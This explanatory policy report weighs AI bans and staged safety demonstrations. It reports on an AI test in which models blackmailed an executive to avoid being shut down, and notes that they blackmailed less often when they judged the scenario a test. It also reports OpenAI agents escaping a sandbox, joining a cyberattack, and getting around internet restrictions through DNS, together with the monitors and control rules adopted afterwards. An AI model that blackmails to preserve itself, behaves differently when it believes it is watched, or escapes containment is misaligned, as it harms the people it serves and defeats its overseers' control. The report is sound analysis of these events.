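Estimating the benefit of a ban requires knowing how many leaks it stopped and how much harm each would have done. Companies rarely publish even the leaks they discover, and the harm may be a competitor's slightly faster progress years later, which nobody would trace back to a chatbot. The number of leaks stopped is easier to get, because a company can set its network filter to record attempts to paste confidential text into a blocked site, which would give a reasonable count.

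A ban also gives an institution time, which helps only if the institution uses it. The changes Italy secured in four weeks lasted long after programmers had made up their lost day of work. The trade-off is worse for a company that takes three years, because each programmer would lose about ten working weeks if the 6.4% loss applied throughout. This is a crude extrapolation, because people adapt and many companies offered in-house tools. But the banned tools also improved enormously after 2023, so the yearly loss could just as easily have grown.

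### Who loses most?

The argument that school bans hurt poorer pupils most depends on two assumptions, that richer pupils use AI more at home and that using it helps them. Pew's autumn 2025 survey supports the first. It found that 62% of teenagers in households earning at least $75,000 used ChatGPT, compared with 52% in poorer households. That gap is smaller than people who make this argument tend to imply.

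Whether the second assumption holds depends on the tool. In the Turkish experiment, practising with an ordinary chatbot left pupils worse prepared for the exam. If the same is true of homework, richer pupils are using more of a tool that harms them, and lending every child the same chatbot would spread the harm. The argument is much stronger for tutors that give hints instead of answers, which families are less likely to find on their own. Even with these tutors, access may not close the gap between pupils, since the strongest pupils gained most in Sierra Leone. A direct test would compare the attainment gap between rich and poor pupils in districts that blocked AI with the gap in similar districts that did not.

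Bans can also be unfair to people who obey them. In 2024, Daniel Carvajal, Catalina Franco and Siri Isaksson asked students at a Norwegian business school whether they would use AI in a course that forbade it. About two-thirds of the men and just over a third of the women said they would. When the course allowed AI, more than 80% of both said they would use it. These answers are stated intentions from one selective school. If the pattern holds elsewhere, an unenforced ban gives an advantage to the people most willing to ignore it.

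### Measured, surveyed and merely asserted

Researchers have measured the short-run effects of losing access to AI tools on programmers, analysts and investors. Nearly all of those measurements come from 2023, and the longest interruption lasted four weeks. They suggest that a brief ban does little harm, but they can't show whether the same is true of a ban that lasts for years. Most evidence on how people evade bans comes from surveys, usually commissioned by companies with a commercial interest in the results.

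Other costs have been asserted but not measured. Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, also reported allies' alarm at the Fable shutdown. The alarm is reasonable, but measuring the shutdown's cost would mean counting the customers who moved to other suppliers because of it. Risk managers said in *Banks must loosen up* that blocking ChatGPT put off recruits, but they gave no figure in public. The claims that school bans widen the gap between rich and poor pupils and that bans prevented serious leaks also rest on assertion.

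Jeremy Bertomeu faulted Italy's regulator. Savat (2023), in *A cautionary tale*, quotes him as saying that regulation should always rest on "careful cost-benefit analyses and public input". The regulator could have consulted the public, at least after the first few days. A cost-benefit analysis would have been much harder, because Bertomeu's own study estimated only the cost, and nobody had put a value on the privacy of the people whose data OpenAI had collected.

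## Do demonstrations staged to warn policymakers work?

Italy's regulator acted on a leak that had already happened. Researchers who worry about future dangers have no such event to show officials, so some of them stage tests instead. The best known is Anthropic's blackmail test, which came up in Congress within weeks but is not known to have led to any law or regulation.

### Why Anthropic staged a blackmail

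A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the team wanted a demonstration it could describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's published account gives the more conventional aim of finding harmful behaviour in tests before it appeared in real use.

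Both can be true, since either aim could lead researchers to keep adjusting a fictional office scenario until the model resorted to blackmail. Anthropic did this and disclosed it.

The model played Alex, an assistant that controlled a company's email. It read that an executive would shut it down at 5 p.m. that day and that he was having an affair. In the main version the researchers also told the model to promote American interests, while the company was moving towards a more global outlook. They closed off milder options with emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the board was out of reach, and that his likely successors agreed with him.

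The researchers ran each of 16 models through this version 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried blackmail in 96% of the runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. Three other models tried it in 15% or fewer. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never tried it with the original prompt, but did in 12% of runs after the researchers made a small addition to the prompt.

No model blackmailed anyone when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. When they kept the threat but gave the model no goal of its own, Opus 4 still tried blackmail in 86% of runs, while GPT-4.1 never did. Explicitly telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its rate from 96% to 37%. These comparisons are more informative than the headline figure because they show what triggered the behaviour and how poorly a simple instruction prevented it, but they are hard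 to fit into a short news story.

### What Congress made of it

Anthropic first described the blackmail in May 2025 in the system card for its Claude 4 models, which covers the models' tests and risks. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported the next day that Opus 4 could "scheme, deceive and attempt to blackmail humans when faced with shutdown". Anthropic did not publish the full set of comparisons until June, about a month after the story.

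Later that June a House committee held a hearing on AI competition with China, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, mentioned the blackmail result in his opening statement, where he asked for tighter export controls and a stronger federal ability to test AI models. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry about an AI using his bank information against him. Clark said no, because Anthropic published this kind of research, and he wanted to see more of it. Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better".

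The test clearly made an impression on Dunn, but it is less clear that he drew the right lesson from it. Anthropic's practical advice was to require human approval for irreversible actions, limit what information a model can see, and be careful about giving it strong goals, but none of that came out of the exchange. Of Clark's two requests, better federal testing follows naturally from the blackmail result, but export controls don't, because they would do nothing about an American model that acts against the American company using it.

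Members also saw other frightening material. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip of what he presented as a rogue AI army. He promoted the AGI Safety Act, a bill that would require very advanced AI to follow human values and the laws that apply to humans. He said the bill was prompted by a remark from OpenAI's chief scientist about building a bunker. Even if the bill had passed, it would be hard to attribute that to the blackmail test.

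California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, comes closer to what Anthropic had called for. It makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. State Senator Scott Wiener added these duties to the bill in July, a few weeks after the blackmail story, but credited an expert group that Newsom had convened the year before. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, but not if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. A developer would therefore not have to report a repeat of the blackmail test.

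The best-documented response came from Anthropic itself. A year later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) described the behaviour as one of several problems that surfaced when the company first assessed a model family's alignment while still training it.

### Stories, briefings and clicks

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) ran a field experiment to test whether stories work better on legislators than plain information. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, they and an AI think tank emailed about 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six messages. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with fact sheets, and the control messages only described the think tank. The researchers also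 varied whether a message stressed competition or ethics.

Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar that December. Compared with the control, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%, and they concluded that the two worked equally well. Ethical and economic framings also worked equally well. Offices in states with no AI laws yet were more likely to respond.

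These are relative increases, so if 10 offices in 100 had responded to the plain message, about 13 would have responded to a story. The researchers measured nothing after the webinar, and a staff member's click on a link doesn't commit a legislator to anything. Still, the evidence suggests that an expert with a fact sheet does about as well as a story, at least at getting an office to read further. This contradicts the common assumption that only stories get an office's attention.

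Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, studied the public instead of policymakers. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article explaining that AI might cause a catastrophe. One article focused on the danger, one stressed promising ways to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope. Participants then rated the risk from 1 to 7.

The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of its readers, 9% gave the extinction risk the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who gave it the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would approve AI systems as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three articles were not statistically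 significant. Readers found the hopeful article more credible and were more likely to believe that regulation would work. Fear increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most, while feelings of hope reduced it.

Johanna warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each emotional tone, so another difference between the articles could explain the results. If the pattern holds, it matters for anyone planning a staged test, because fear alone seems to push people towards stopping a technology, while support for an agency also depends on believing that the agency could do its job.

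A third approach compared messages about different dangers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, ranked last.

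This method only ranks messages against each other, and the survey had no group that saw no message. Existential risk could therefore come last and still persuade many people. One weak message can lower the score of a whole theme. Mental health scored in the middle when a single line about an AI therapist was left out, but lower with it included. The researchers also didn't check whether anyone signed a petition or called a representative. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw a threat to their own job as a political issue.

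Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at online searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through May and June 2025, when the blackmail test was in the news, and until late August, when newspapers reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. His death appears to have interested the public in regulation, while the staged test had no visible effect on searches. Anthropic was aiming at policymakers, though, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that when the public isn't paying attention to an issue, officials and organised interests mostly decide it. The test could therefore matter without public interest if it impressed a few well-placed officials.

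Both surveys took their measurements in one sitting, as did the experiment in which vivid stories about a single victim raised concern more than statistics did. None of them shows whether the effect would last until a legislature votes.

### Why a staged test may not persuade

About a year after the blackmail test, David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called it irresponsible. According to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said the researchers had reworked the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline. He argued that the model was only following instructions in a setup where blackmail was the one logical result, and that nobody had since seen this behaviour outside a test.

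Sacks was right that the researchers tuned the scenario. Anthropic said it had repeatedly changed the prompts to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave. But the same prompts drew blackmail from most of the other companies' models, which the researchers had not used for tuning. The claim that the models were following instructions is weaker still, since Opus 4 usually resorted to blackmail even without an assigned goal and sometimes did so after being told not to. Sacks and Anthropic hardly disagreed about real cases, since Anthropic had said that it knew of none and did not expect such scenarios to be common with the models of the time.

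A sceptic can usually explain away a staged demonstration. Once people have read the prompt, the model's response seems obvious, even if they wouldn't have predicted it. Researchers could guard against this by asking sceptics to write down beforehand how often they expect each model to misbehave.

Sceptics also have different doubts. Some don't believe a model would act against its owners. Others accept that it might, but expect AI to remain too weak to do much harm, or think no sensible company would let it control company email unsupervised. The blackmail test is evidence only about the first doubt. It wouldn't persuade someone who trusts companies to be careful, but the popularity of OpenClaw, an agent that many people gave unsupervised control of their email, might.

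The artificial setting is a more serious problem. Anthropic acknowledged that its prompts put the affair and the shutdown close together, which may have nudged the models into treating the affair as something they were meant to use. In 2025 researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute criticized work on AI "scheming" more broadly, comparing it to the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which scientists relied on striking anecdotes and attributed human motives to the apes.

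Anthropic tested whether Opus 4 could tell that the blackmail scenario was fake by asking it, in 500 runs, to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model said "test" in 64.8% of the runs and blackmailed in 6.5% of those. It said "real" in 21.4% and blackmailed in 55.1% of those. It did not commit itself in the rest, so the overall blackmail rate must have been between 16% and 30%, far below the rate without the question. A sceptic can conclude that the model usually saw through the story, and a worried reader that it behaves worse when it thinks the stakes are real. Anthropic cautioned that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so the experiment can't settle the matter.

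Repeated warnings might also lose their effect. Nobody has measured this for AI warnings, but there is evidence from tornado warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. The comparison is imperfect because a tornado warning is a forecast, while the blackmail test showed only that blackmail could happen. Sacks nevertheless treated the quiet year that followed as evidence against the test. Researchers who want a memorable story run this risk, since people easily remember the blackmail and forget that the test was not a prediction.

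### A race that a warning does not slow

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a warning shot, meaning a real but limited AI disaster, would not persuade everyone to slow down, contrary to what some people expect. In the model, two rivals race to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the mental work humans can. In its simplest form, the winner takes the whole prize, worth V. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both rivals suffer a loss D, whoever caused it.

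Deploying first is then worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, while letting the rival deploy is worth −(1 − π)D. The disaster term cancels, so each side deploys as long as πV is greater than I.

Suppose the prize V is 50, the probability of disaster π is 0.5, the cost of deploying first I is 10, and the loss from a disaster D is 100. Deploying first is worth −35 and coming second is worth −50, so both sides race to deploy although they expect to lose. If a frightening accident convinces them that D is 200, deploying first is worth −85 and coming second −100, so deploying first is still better by 15. Tan calls the range of prizes for which both sides race at an expected loss the suicide region, and it widens as D grows. In this example it runs from 20 to 120 before the accident and from 20 to 220 after it.

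The model leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys, which would be worth 0 to both. Tan assumes that the race has already started and the rival will not stop. He cites a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the rivals can still choose to cooperate. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of being first, so a warning that makes the disaster look worse could help. Whether a warning helps therefore largely depends on whether each side believes the other can still be stopped.

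Tan also assumes that a warning changes only people's estimate of D. The blackmail test was evidence about π, the chance that a system is safe, and π does not cancel out. If a warning lowered both rivals' estimate of π from 0.5 to 0.15 in the same example, deploying first would be worth −87.5 and deploying second −85, so both would wait. A smaller drop, to 0.4, would not stop them. But Tan points out that if each side thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, a more frightening disaster gives it more reason to deploy first.

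Tan allows that a severe enough warning could work by producing new rules. Requiring the first mover to post money that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate would raise the cost of rushing, and sharing the prize would reduce the reward. The model is therefore a reason to judge a warning by the rules that follow it, because fear alone does not change the incentives. Tan has not tested the model against the behaviour of real developers. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from the public fits Tan's model only partly. The company delayed that release because of its own tests, but launched a successor two months later.

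### When officials did act

People who favour demonstrations can point to Mythos. About a month after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, an administration that had cancelled its predecessor's AI safety order was drafting plans to review models before release, something that years of abstract argument about AI risk had not achieved.

But the Mythos demonstration differed from the blackmail test. Mythos found real flaws in software that people were using, so nobody could call the setting artificial. The demonstration also concerned what hostile people could do with a model, a threat that security officials already understood. That may be why Sacks dismissed the blackmail test but defended the order that took Fable, a later model, off the market over a jailbreak.

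Greater concern also did not lead to a well-designed rule. The June order set up only a voluntary framework, and the suspension of Fable was based on a weak finding and perhaps partly on a feud with Anthropic.

Staged tests have a longer record in computer security. In June 1997 a team from the US National Security Agency posed as hackers and used freely available tools to break into Pentagon networks. The exercise, called Eligible Receiver, alarmed senior officials, and in late 1998 the Pentagon created a task force to defend its networks. The exercise was not the only cause, since real intrusions in February 1998 had added to the pressure. It had an advantage over the blackmail test because officials saw their own systems fail.

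A vivid test on real equipment can still draw a disappointing response. In 2007 engineers at Idaho National Laboratory sent commands that made a large diesel generator shake itself apart, and CNN broadcast the video. The industry body responsible for the power grid's reliability had advised utilities on how to protect themselves, but in 2008 members of Congress accused it of overstating how many had done so.

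The test had caused concern, but officials could not quickly make utilities act on it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that governments should build the legal and technical means of halting AI development now, so that the means exist if political will ever appears. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of current AI development. Their list of about 400 research questions includes how to learn the right lessons from an AI emergency. Readers who reject the forecast of extinction can still agree that alarm is more useful when officials already have the power to act on it.

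No published experiment has tracked the effects of a staged AI test from legislators' first reactions through to the quality of the resulting rule. The political scientist Adam Zelizer has shown that part of this is feasible. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he described briefing about 75 members of a southern state legislature on four bills each, chosen at random from 16, to see whether the information changed their positions. Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI bills, showing some legislators a staged test and giving others the same finding in plain figures. They could then compare the bills each group sponsored and have experts judge how well each bill matched the risk, without knowing which group had sponsored it.

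## How much should one demonstration change a policy, and what helps institutions get it right?

To judge whether a rule matches a risk, someone first has to decide how much the demonstration revealed about the risk. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief after new evidence, gives a way to work this out. Call the belief that a system is unusually dangerous D, and the demonstration E. In words, E could have come about with D true or with D false, and the new probability of D is the share of the total chance of E that comes from D being true. In symbols:

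P(D given E) = P(E given D) × P(D) ÷ [P(E given D) × P(D) + P(E given not D) × P(not D)]

### Would a safer system do the same?

Suppose officials put the chance that a new model is unusually dangerous at 0.30, and researchers then show the model writing attack code. A dangerous model would do this with probability 0.95. If nine in ten ordinary models would do it too, the dangerous case contributes 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 and the ordinary case 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. The officials' new estimate should be 0.285 ÷ (0.285 + 0.63), or 0.31, so they have learned almost nothing. If only one in 20 ordinary models would do it, the ordinary case contributes 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035, and the estimate rises to 0.285 ÷ (0.285 + 0.035), or 0.89.

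The two cases differ only in how safer systems behave, which a video of the demonstration wouldn't show. With these starting figures, the belief rises above one half only if fewer than about 41% of ordinary models would have done the same thing.

Amazon's finding about Fable 5 was close to the 0.90 case, because Anthropic reported that every weaker model it tried could write the same attack code. That gave the government little reason to single out Fable. It could still have been a reason to worry about AI models in general, since a result they all share may mean that all are harmless or that all help attackers. That worry could have justified a rule for every developer, but not a rule for a single developer.

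How much a demonstration should change a policy also depends on how hard someone searched for the failure. Suppose a well-protected model fails on one hostile prompt in 1,000. A researcher who tries ten prompts has about a 1% chance of getting through, and one who tries 3,000 has a 95% chance. A jailbreak is therefore strong evidence of weak protection in the first case and almost no evidence of it in the second, unless the report also includes the number of failed attempts.

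Samsung's three leaks were a demonstration that should have changed minds. If managers had expected one leak every five years, the chance of three in 20 days would have been less than one in a million, so they had good reason to conclude that their expectation was wrong, whatever they thought about chatbots in general.

Another mistake is to count retellings of one demonstration as new evidence. If a demonstration is three times as likely when a system is dangerous as when it is not, it raises the probability that the system is dangerous from 0.30 to 0.56. A second, independent demonstration of the same strength raises it to 0.79. Ten articles about the first demonstration add nothing, but an official who hears the story from a newspaper, a parent and a colleague can easily count it three times.

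Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and sensible people may disagree widely about them. The formula is still useful because it shows which fact is missing. An official who doesn't know whether the second figure is 0.05 or 0.90 can ask someone to run the same test on a system the institution already trusts, which often takes only a few hours. Frightened people also tend to neglect probability, so it helps to write down both figures before choosing a rule.

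### Which rule costs least?

Believing that something is dangerous doesn't settle what to do about it, because every rule has a cost. In an example with invented numbers, a firm's employees use a public chatbot, and the firm faces a 10% chance each year of a leak that would cost it $20 million. A ban would cost the firm $3 million a year in useful work, and 40% of the use would continue in secret. An approved tool would cut leaks by 70% and cost $0.5 million a year.

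| Rule | Expected cost of leaks | Other cost | Total if a leak costs $20 million | Total if a leak costs $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $2.0 million | None | $2.0 million | $20 million |
| Ban that 40% evade | $0.8 million | $3.0 million | $3.8 million | $11 million |
| Approved tool | $0.6 million | $0.5 million | $1.1 million | $6.5 million |

(The two middle columns are for a $20 million leak.)

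If a leak would cost $20 million, the ban is the worst of the three options, because it costs more in lost work than it saves in leaks. If a leak would cost $200 million and there is no approved tool, the ban is the better choice, costing $11 million compared with $20 million for doing nothing. The ban becomes cheaper than doing nothing once the cost of a leak passes $50 million. The approved tool is the cheapest option at both leak sizes, which fits what the large companies eventually did, though a small firm might not be able to get one at that price.

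Bayes' rule can be combined with these costs to judge whether a demonstration should change the policy. Suppose the 0.10 chance of a leak is an average over two possibilities: a dangerous chatbot, with a 0.31 chance of a leak each year, and an ordinary one, with a 0.01 chance. A belief of 0.30 that the chatbot is dangerous gives 0.10. The weak demonstration raises that belief to 0.31, which leaves the chance of a leak at about 0.10, so the best policy does not change. The strong one raises the chance of a leak to 0.28. With a $20 million leak, having no rule then costs $5.5 million, the ban $5.2 million, and the approved tool $2.2 million. The ban is now slightly better than no rule, but the approved tool is still the best of the three. Even strong evidence of danger may therefore be a better argument for an approved tool than for a ban.

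The table assumes that secret use is no riskier than open use was before. It also treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $20 million as equal to a certain loss of $2 million, which would be reckless for a firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $20 million. Some harms, such as the exposure of a patient's records, have no agreed price, so the table leaves them out. A school or ministry that can't fill in the table can still ask which missing figure would change its decision.

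### The case for a short ban

A ban can make sense until a better option is available. Suppose that in the same invented firm a leak would cost $200 million and an approved tool will be ready in three months. Over those months, the expected cost is $5 million with no rule and $2.75 million with a ban. Keeping the ban for another year after the tool arrives would cost $11 million, which is $4.5 million more than the $6.5 million cost of using the tool.

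A short ban can also make sense when an institution doesn't know how bad the harm would be. If the firm thinks a leak is equally likely to cost $20 million or $200 million, and an audit will settle the question in three months, the expected cost until then is $1.85 million with a ban and $2.75 million without one. If the audit finds the lower figure, the firm can lift the ban.

Writing about land development in 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that someone who expects to learn more has an extra reason to put off a step that can't be undone, even if that person is indifferent to risk. Leicht and Phillips-Robins give two AI examples, releasing an open-source model and exporting advanced chips. A government can't recall either one afterward, and in the model's case anyone can copy the files and users can remove the safeguards.

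This argument holds only if new information is coming and the delay is long enough for someone to act. A ban sometimes prevents the first, because nobody learns how a tool behaves in a classroom where nobody may use it. New York's high-school pilots at least allow some learning during the moratorium. How long a delay has to be depends on the risk. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that a few weeks may have been all that software companies needed to repair the flaws Mythos found, but building defences against a biological weapon takes far longer. A three-week pause on a model that could help design such a weapon would achieve little by itself.

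Delay can also do permanent harm. If defenders lose access to a model that finds flaws in hospital software, then during the pause attackers may exploit a flaw it would have found. The argument favours caution only when the harm from going ahead is harder to undo than the harm from waiting.

### Bing's five-question limit

In February 2023, Microsoft limited conversations with Bing's new chatbot, a much milder measure than a ban, after the chatbot began to alarm people. It had told a New York Times columnist that he was unhappily married and insisted to another user that the year was still 2022. Microsoft said that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, according to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*.

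The company then limited each session to five turns (a turn is a question and its reply) and each user to 50 turns a day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Each new session started with no memory of earlier ones.

This limit addressed long chats, which Microsoft thought caused the trouble, and left nearly everyone's searches unaffected. It was set at five questions a session, well below the 15 or so at which the trouble reportedly began. That wide margin was acceptable because Microsoft could change the limit at any time. Within days, after users asked for longer chats, it raised the limits to six turns a session and 60 a day. They rose to 20 a session and 200 a day by the end of March, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's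 session limit* (2023), and to 30 a session and 300 a day in June, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

It is unclear whether Microsoft's limit on chat length worked, because the company did not publish counts of disturbing conversations before and after, and the model was also improving. Users complained about short chats every day, while nobody complained about a disturbing reply that the limit had prevented, so all the pressure was to loosen it. Windows Central described the limit as a response to false and inaccurate answers, but it was the wrong remedy for those because it could not prevent errors in the first reply.

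### Courts and invented citations

Courts could respond to AI errors more easily than most institutions, because anyone with a legal database can check whether a cited case exists. In a 2023 injury suit against the airline Avianca, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He didn't need a new rule, because lawyers in federal court already had to make reasonable efforts to check the law they cite.

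Other judges wrote rules anyway. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked everything it drafted. Michael Newman, a federal judge in Ohio, forbade the use of AI in preparing filings, except for legal and internet search engines. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a certificate like Starr's in late 2023, but dropped it the next year after lawyers objected. By contrast, the Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in force since January 2025, permits AI and doesn't require lawyers to disclose it, but holds them responsible for what they file.

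Courts kept receiving invented citations. By the end of 2025 Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had collected several hundred decisions from around the world that dealt with them, many involving people without a lawyer. In June 2025 the High Court in London concluded that guidance to lawyers was not enough by itself and warned that offenders could face contempt proceedings.

The growing count doesn't show that the rules failed, because far more people were using AI to write filings and courts had started to look for fakes. A fair test would compare the rate of invented citations per filing in courts that require a certificate with the rate in similar courts that don't. Without that comparison, the strongest point in favour of the Illinois approach is that it punishes the error itself. Banning the tool doesn't help lawyers who already check their citations, and the judge's standing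 order probably won't be read by lawyers who don't.

Opposing lawyers and court clerks also have to look up every cited case, though, and a tired clerk may miss a fake one. If fakes became common enough to overwhelm them, a stricter rule would be easier to justify.

### Scoring a jailbreak

After the government lifted its controls on Fable in June 2026, Anthropic proposed a scale for deciding how serious a jailbreak is. It has four criteria:

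- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do;
- breadth: how many different attacks the same technique makes possible;
- ease of weaponisation: how much skill and how many attempts someone needs to turn it into a real attack;
- discoverability: how easily someone can get hold of the technique.

The capability gain criterion is essentially the question from the Bayes example of whether a safer system would do the same. Amazon's finding would have scored low on it but might have scored higher on discoverability, since researchers found the method within two days of the model's release, although they did not publish it.

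The scale fits the way Anthropic protects its models. Its classifiers block some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within that margin, a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Someone who hears only that a user "bypassed the safeguards" can't tell which of these happened. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using against power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to start on countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. It also planned to have a team watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

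The June proposal did not settle how to combine the four scores. If they were averaged, a technique that gave an expert a workable weapon design would get a moderate score if it needed expert skill and was hard to find, because it would score low on those two criteria. For catastrophic harms, a very high score for capability gain should probably be enough to trigger a response on its own.

The companies drafting the scale also sell the models it would rate, so officials may not trust their scores. On June 12 the Commerce Department had a finding that Anthropic called minor, and there was no neutral party to settle the matter. A shared scale would have helped only if the government's own testers, rather than Anthropic, had used it to score the finding that afternoon.

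### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI faced a far more serious event the following month. In July 2026, thousands of AI agents that it was testing broke out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and hundreds of them joined a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged dozens of other incidents, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. A properly contained system should almost never do any of this, so by the test in the Bayes example, these incidents were very strong evidence of bad containment.

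OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through their tools. It then reviewed the work one job at a time and restarted what it judged safe. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it meant to release. When it announced these measures on August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and it was moving safety research to the new, more secure environments first.

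OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Detectors inspected the model's internal activity at every step and passed suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within the next 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

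This rule makes stopping the default when staff are unsure, which removes much of the temptation to wait for more evidence. But it could let an agent run for up to an hour after the system flags it, and thousands of agents can do a lot in that time.

On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and was introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Four days later another agent, which had no permission to use the internet, got out by sending questions to a public chatbot through a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI admitted that the incident had "exposed a gap in our controls". It stopped running its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further, and the pause ended on October 1.

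The September escape shows that the August controls were not good enough, as Kahn points out. They may still have reduced the harm, since sending questions to a chatbot is much less serious than attacking a company, but even this is doubtful. Transluce, an independent research group, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange at about the same time.

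More permanent rules followed. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning. OpenAI described it as an aspiration that these would become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation use. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out rules for research, internal use and public release. Training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the rules.

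The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so the figure doesn't include the time people take to decide. The automatic stop is the bigger improvement because it removes that delay for the one event that OpenAI had twice failed to prevent. The rules are too new for anyone to know how well they work.

OpenAI bore most of the burden of these pauses, which made them easier to justify than a government order, but it also decided when to end them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. That may be true, but a developer's assurance is weak evidence, since OpenAI presumably thought its August controls were adequate when it restarted training.

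### Criteria agreed beforehand

OpenAI wrote its rules after the event, but several researchers want institutions to decide in advance which events count and how to respond to each. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that before releasing a model, a developer write a structured argument that it does not threaten national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could help contain the harm, investigate the cause and require changes from every relevant developer.

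Under Ortega's definition, people must commit to a claim before they see the frightening result. If Anthropic had formally claimed that nobody could get past any of Fable's safeguards, Amazon's finding would have refuted the claim. If it had claimed only that nobody could unlock a whole class of dangerous abilities, the finding would have weakened the claim slightly, and a report to the agency would have been enough. Developers might respond by making claims too vague for any event to weaken, so someone would have to reject such claims before release.

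The proposal covers models after their public release, though Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such arguments for internal use too. The attack on Hugging Face shows why they should, since the agents that carried it out were still in testing.

Written criteria can also fail without anyone noticing. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten cases. Five would have qualified for escalation, two for a lesser alert and three for neither. The criteria worked well on sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used AI.

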